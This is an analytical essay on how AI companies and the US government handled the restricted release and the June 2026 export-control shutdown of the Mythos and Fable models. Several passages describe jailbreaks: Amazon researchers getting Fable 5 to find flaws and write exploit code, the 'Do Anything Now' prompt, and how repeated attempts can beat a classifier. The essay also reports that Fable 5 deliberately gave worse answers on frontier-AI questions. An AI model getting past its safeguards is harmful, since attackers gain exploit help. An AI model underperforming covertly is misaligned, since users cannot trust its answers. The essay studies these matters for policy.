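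A company has an obvious reason not to say publicly that it is reconsidering a release because a competitor has a similar model. It would be admitting that its own model is no longer special. If two companies each use the other's model to justify a release, both could also lower their standards without either deciding to.

### What the written frameworks required

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview, and the system card helps explain why. Anthropic adopted the third version of the policy in February 2026. Earlier versions required it to decide which safety level a model needed and apply that level's protections. The new version still has capability thresholds but puts more weight on an overall judgment of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed,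 it must publicly explain how the new model changes the assessment.

The system card assesses four kinds of catastrophic risk under this policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' intentions, and the automation of research. Hacking is not among them, and Anthropic assessed it in a separate chapter. None of the four risks would have prevented a release. Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would stay low even if it made Mythos Preview generally available.

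In the discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, people who follow the company closely disagreed about what this meant. One view was that the policy had failed to control the release. A commenter replied that Anthropic had seen a specific danger outside the policy and limited access because of it. The commenter seems right about what happened. But if the policy has no rule for the danger that led Anthropic to withhold its most capable model, it leaves out something important.

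Another post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, argues that Anthropic broke the policy's rule on timing. The dispute is about when the model counted as publicly deployed. Anthropic treated 7 April as the date, although several partners had already been using the model for weeks. The timing matters because publishing on time is one of the few things the policy clearly requires.

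In June, the framework came closer to setting a real limit because of biological risks. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. This required protections such as classifiers and stronger security for the model weights. The next threshold concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

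Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell below the threshold, but said the judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six two-person teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice against an engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are far too few to settle the question, but I can see why Anthropic added new biology classifiers to Fable 5 even though it thought the model was below the threshold.

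The other two companies have written rules that do cover hacking. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, one of which concerns help with cyberattacks. When a model reaches such a level, the 2025 version requires an internal governance body to accept the case that its safeguards are adequate before Google makes it generally available. Both frameworks set a condition for release but no minimum waiting period, so a company may release a model as soon as the condition is met.

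OpenAI's framework also puts the third ground in writing. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is more honest than relaxing the rules quietly, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

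### Who decides, and who may object

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's assessment of risk. The decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not come from this policy, so the policy did not specify who could reverse it. Outside testers contribute to Anthropic's launch decisions, but the company does not describe any right for them to stop a launch.

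In the spring, most outside pressure was for wider access. *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* (Urwin, 2026) reports that the Trump administration wanted more companies and agencies to use Mythos Preview, and that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup reportedly got access to test it at officials' urging. Customers and investors also tend to want a release. The people whom a premature release would hurt, such as patients of a hospital that criminals shut down using the model, have no comparable way to object beforehand.

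None of the three companies appears to have published a date for reconsidering its decision. Anthropic had promised a report within 90 days of announcing Glasswing, but the report was to cover what it had learned, not whether to reconsider. It released Fable 5 before the 90 days were up. If a company has stated neither a date nor a test, it can say the time was right whenever it releases the model.

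### Publicity, computing power, price and copying

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's limited release "fear-based marketing" and argued that it was an excuse for Anthropic to keep technology and power to itself. Urwin notes that OpenAI then restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber in much the same way. This makes Altman less credible, but he could still be right, since both companies may have found that a dangerous product attracts attention.

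Anthropic benefited from the publicity. But tests by the British government's institute confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, so even if Anthropic was advertising, its claims were largely accurate. A company that only wanted attention would also have little reason to keep the hacking abilities restricted seven months later, when news coverage had moved on to newer models.

A company without enough chips to serve millions of customers might rather call its model dangerous than admit the shortage. The terms on which Fable 5 came back on 1 July hint at scarcity. For a week, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to pay extra. But these terms also show that Anthropic can ration an expensive model openly, without a safety argument. Outsiders don't know how much spare capacity it had in April, so a shortage remains a possible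 explanation for the first two months but a much less plausible one afterwards.

Mythos Preview was expensive, and *Behold Mythos!*, from DeepLearning.AI, put the price of its two successors at around half as much. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 cost the same, although one would expect vetted customers to keep paying more for a model others can't have if the restriction were meant to create scarcity. Google set an even lower introductory price for Argon, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a quarter of what Anthropic charges for version 5.2. Google seems to have wanted customers quickly, which is a commercial motive for ending a restriction early.

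**Protection from copying.** There is documentary evidence for this motive. Fable 5's new classifiers block four subjects, and two of them, distillation and building frontier models, would help Anthropic's competitors. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. By 11 June, Anthropic had switched these questions to an Opus model. Anthropic's explanation is that it worries about speeding up developers who may build equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards. It also mentions that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models.

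Anthropic had both safety and business reasons to choose the classifiers it did, and outsiders can't separate the two. Fear of copying explains the decision to withhold the model less well, because a company mainly afraid of that would also have withheld the model's coding and reasoning abilities, which Anthropic began selling in June.

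## When a government steps in

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

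### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Within days the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts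 that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The order also covered Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had deliberately given fewer safeguards and offered to users it had vetted. Those users lost access too, although a jailbreak of Fable 5 was no reason to distrust them. *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*, from Keeping Pace News, describes an open letter in which security leaders objected that restricting Fable weakened American defenders and did little to hinder their adversaries.

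On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, as well as foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed off, and the letter made no exception even for foreign researchers at Anthropic who might have helped repair its safeguards.

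The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over when the foreign members of Project Glasswing could get access to Mythos 5.

### Two accounts of the Amazon report

The Amazon researchers' prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little to gain from a false alarm.

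Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known flaws. It later ran the report's examples through other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

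The government's account comes mostly from officials speaking afterwards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. The official who spoke to Axios gave another reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

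These accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic showed that the flaws in the report were easy to find, but the same technique might still have worked on harder ones, and a cautious official might have worried about that. In July, Anthropic also listed exploit development among the activities Fable 5 should block, so the demonstration code was a failure of the safeguards even if a much weaker model could have written it.

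Still, the public evidence favours Anthropic. The government has published no example of Fable 5 doing something dangerous that other models could not do. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the earlier version justified a worldwide ban.

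The other reason was to give the government a head start on strengthening its systems, which would have applied even if nobody had found a jailbreak. But nobody in government has said publicly that this work was finished when the ban ended 18 days later.

An outside test in July makes the government's choice of target look odder. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that less than $300 was enough to break the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, while those of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. FAR.AI published these results after Anthropic had repaired its classifier, so they are weak evidence of how Fable 5 would have done in June. But if the government's standard was that a safeguard must not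 break, other companies were further from meeting it.

### The repair

During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier aimed at the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases.

That figure applies to one technique, not to jailbreaks in general. A determined user can also keep trying. If one attempt in a hundred got through and attempts were independent, a user who made a hundred would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that the few answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. It also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and should notice a hundred attempts at the same thing.

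Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. The improved safeguards it announced in September reduced these interruptions.

If Anthropic was right about the Amazon report, the repair made almost nobody safer, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5 blocks and could give an attacker the same help. The extra blocks mainly got Anthropic permission to sell its model again.

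### A score for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for rating how serious the Amazon finding was, although one has existed for software flaws for years. On the day the ban ended, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It had published a first version by 3 July, when Mitchell (2026) reported on it in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*.

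The scale is called Cyber Jailbreak Severity and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores to get its level. They may raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it. The last column applies the criteria to the Amazon report, based on public accounts.

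| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | the attacker gets well beyond what existing tools offer | zero if Anthropic is right, high if Sacks is |
| Breadth | the same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | above zero, since it found more than one flaw |
| Ease of use in an attack | little effort or skill at prompting is needed | prompting seems to have been simple, but only one flaw came with attack code |
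| Ease of finding | the technique is public, or easy to hit upon | low while Amazon kept it private, higher if others could easily guess it |

If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, scoring stops at the first criterion and the result is CJS-0, the lowest possible rating, however broad or easy the technique is. On Anthropic's evidence, the technique in the Amazon report gets that rating. If it really made a cyber weapon work, it would score near the top on capability gain, and the other criteria would raise the total.

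Breadth matters because some jailbreaks work on almost any forbidden request. CNAS (2026) describes an early one for ChatGPT, "Do Anything Now", as a passage of text that users could add to their requests. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Amazon's technique was this broad.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it just before then would have been serious, because no other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

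This is sensible for judging a single finding, but the baseline includes every other widely available model, so one careless developer lowers the score of everyone else's jailbreaks. After enough careless releases, a technique that would have been an emergency in June might count as informational, even though an attacker could do just as much damage with it.

It also matters who runs the test. In June, while its best product was off the market, Anthropic itself tested whether weaker models could match Fable 5. Its result may well be correct, but a government would be right to want someone else to repeat the test.

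After Anthropic's draft, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, proposed its own rating system in November, modelled on CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy, which is close to Anthropic's draft. A government can use a shared scale to see how serious the industry thinks a finding is, but it must still decide at what level to act, and no American agency appears to have adopted a threshold.

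Anthropic also opened a public channel for reporting jailbreaks of Fable 5 that involve hacking. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises its terms. Researchers do not have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may publish once they have agreed on timing with Anthropic, and may warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. But Anthropic does not pay for reports, and the channel does not cover jailbreaks that involve biology. Most other labs exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes entirely.

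### Was the order lawful?

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement immediately, without public consultation, by sending the company an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never sent one that covered every foreigner.

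Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert quoted in Dawn said the department had never used that power before. The second is a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. That rule could support a ban on Chinese users, but it is an odd basis for banning Canadian users.

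The larger difficulty is that it is unclear whether anything left the country, since customers send requests to a model on Anthropic's computers and never receive the weights. The department said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and companies have relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown reasons that Congress would have little need for such a law if the department already had the power to control remote access.

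Rozenshtein still thinks the government had a plausible argument. The law also controls information needed to develop or use certain restricted items, including tools for cyberattacks, and a model's answers might contain such information. But a ban on all access makes sense only if the safeguards fail to stop those answers, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they do.

Anthropic had little protection in the meantime. It received no written reasons it could answer and had no hearing before the order took effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments would have examined an ordinary licence application, S&P Global (2026) reported. Once the order was in effect, Anthropic could apply for licences, negotiate or go to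 court, and it negotiated. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued. Since the government lifted the order at the end of June, a court may never decide whether the order was lawful.

Some members of Congress were uneasy about this. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), sent on 18 June, called the order a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole American AI industry. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

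The suspicion of favouritism is hard to prove or dismiss. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Just Security pointed out that the department could end such speculation by publishing what the threat was and what a company must do to remove it. The department does not appear to have done so.

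### Voluntary testing

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that was supposed to settle how the government deals with such models. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary testing system, in which developers could give officials a new model up to 30 days before its release and work with them to choose trusted partners for early access. The order also created the clearinghouse for software flaws later named Gold Eagle. It explicitly avoided licensing, which Sacks had opposed because he thought licences would entrench the biggest labs, but the Commerce Department's letter imposed a licence on one of them.

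When the ban ended, Anthropic made several commitments:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to the model and its safeguards, with staff to help officials test both before a broad release.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the repairs.
- It will provide computing power for government research, and work with other developers towards a shared voluntary standard.

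These are useful, but the problem in June was that nobody had settled beforehand what sort of finding would be bad enough to stop a release or withdraw a model. The American government, the British AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Without an agreed threshold, a longer test could end in the same quarrel.

It is doubtful that the system is fully voluntary. Asked in July what would make the next company come forward, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order. Another developer had already said, on 26 June, that it had shown the government its new models and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Google took part in the voluntary process in the autumn, before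 it opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public.

The order of 12 June is no longer in force, but it still affects what companies do. A developer that declines a voluntary test must now consider that it could lose its best product at short notice.

Several companies would prefer a law. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models that failed, with protection against political favouritism. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) likewise argued that government testing of the most advanced models should be mandatory before release. A law could specify who runs the tests,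 what counts as failing and where a company can appeal, all of which are now left to whichever officials are in office.

### The government as a user

The government that decides who may use these models also wants to use them. On 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency to help the agency use Mythos for offensive operations, meaning breaking into other people's computers.

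The same newsletter described an experiment in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview recent patches and asked it to work out how to attack machines that had not installed them. The model first demonstrated a flaw in Windows within 31 minutes. Across 21 such flaws, it built eight different exploits, the slowest in under six hours. An agency that spies on foreign networks can use this ability every time a software maker publishes a fix.

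Four days before that report, Trump had signed a national security memorandum telling military and intelligence agencies to update their buying rules within 120 days so they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. The administration was speeding up its own access in the week before it cut off access for everyone else.

This creates a conflict of interest much like the one over secret software flaws, where the agency that wants to exploit a flaw helps decide whether to reveal it. Glasswing exists to get flaws fixed, and some fixes may break exploits that the NSA relies on. A ban on foreign users also leaves foreign networks worse defended, including some that the agency targets. There is no public evidence that this conflict influenced the June order. But the officials who assess whether a model is too dangerous for foreigners work for a government that gains something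 when foreigners don't have it, and no outside body checks their assessment.

Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it needs the government's goodwill to sell its models and in June was preparing to list its shares. That will make it hard for the company to refuse a request from the NSA, or to complain loudly about an order it thinks is unjustified.

Foreign customers may also notice a risk of surveillance. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on research into how states exploit their control of banking and internet networks. A state with that control can cut others off, as the US government did in June, or monitor what passes through. The conversations that Anthropic stores could include a foreign power company's list of its unfixed security flaws. Nobody has alleged that American agencies read such records, but a foreign security service would be negligent to ignore the possibility.

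### Allies without a switch of their own

By 9 June, Australia, Canada, the European Union, New Zealand and South Korea had said they had access to Mythos Preview. Britain had it from the start as a member of Glasswing, and its AI Security Institute also tests new models before release. These governments had mostly arranged access with Anthropic. On 12 June, Lutnick's order covered the newer model that Anthropic was offering them as an upgrade, and they learned that they needed Washington's agreement too.

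The order made no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, and CEPA wrote that the decision hurt defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Companies that used Fable 5 through a big cloud provider lost access when Anthropic's direct customers did. Some had built the model into their daily operations, which stopped mid-task. Ordinary contracts offered no remedy because the supplier had cut off access to comply with the law.

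Most countries in this position cannot realistically build a rival to the leading models. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, and the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski, who write from Britain, recommend a mixture of cheaper measures.

| Measure | Rough cost | Main limit |
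|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight or licensed models on computers at home | tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | open models trail the best ones at hacking tasks |
| Adapt open models to national languages and needs | under $10 million per model | does little for cyber defence |
| Test models independently and train people to run them | tens of millions of dollars a year | shows what a model can do but doesn't secure access to it |
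| Negotiate guarantees of access with producing states | mostly diplomatic | a promise may not survive a crisis |

They also advise important organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to practise switching to an open model run domestically. Then a sudden withdrawal would leave them with a worse tool instead of none. Since there are only two producing countries, the second supplier would usually be Chinese. Few Western governments will want to send the code of their power grid to a Chinese company, which leaves the open model as their realistic fallback.

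Even access to open-weight models depends partly on the US government, which was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese ones in July. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough chips to run them, since a download site can close as suddenly as a hosted service.

Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and it has one of the best testing institutes in the world. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Britain can buy a decent fallback but not guaranteed access to American models, so Woodward and Rogoyski consider its remaining problem mainly diplomatic.

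They want governments to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exceptions for allies, as governments do for energy supplies. They also want producing states to keep models available to foreign security agencies, hospitals and power companies even when they restrict everyone else. The letter of 26 June made a similar exception for organisations in the United States, but it came two weeks late. If Lutnick had made that exception on 12 June and included allied defenders, he could have stopped the public from using Fable 5 without taking Mythos 5 away from the people protecting their networks.

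The history of GPS is a reason to doubt that promises will be enough. For years the United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and its European allies still built their own system, Galileo. Satellites were expensive, but a country could finish building them, whereas a country that builds its own frontier model has to build another one the next year.

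Export controls on AI can harm a country even if they eventually fail, as controls on encryption did in the 1990s. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot use such controls to stop frontier AI from spreading, but controls that fail after two years still leave a country without the best defensive tools for two years. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works, though they admit that they are generalising from a single case. Kessler's remark to Congress supports them. The opposing view is that June was an accident that officials will not want to repeat, given how quickly they reversed it.

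They also warn against spending too much on any of this. The AI-assisted attacks seen so far mostly exploited old weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. For a country with little money, fixing those will almost certainly do more good today than training its own model, and no foreign government can take the fixes away.
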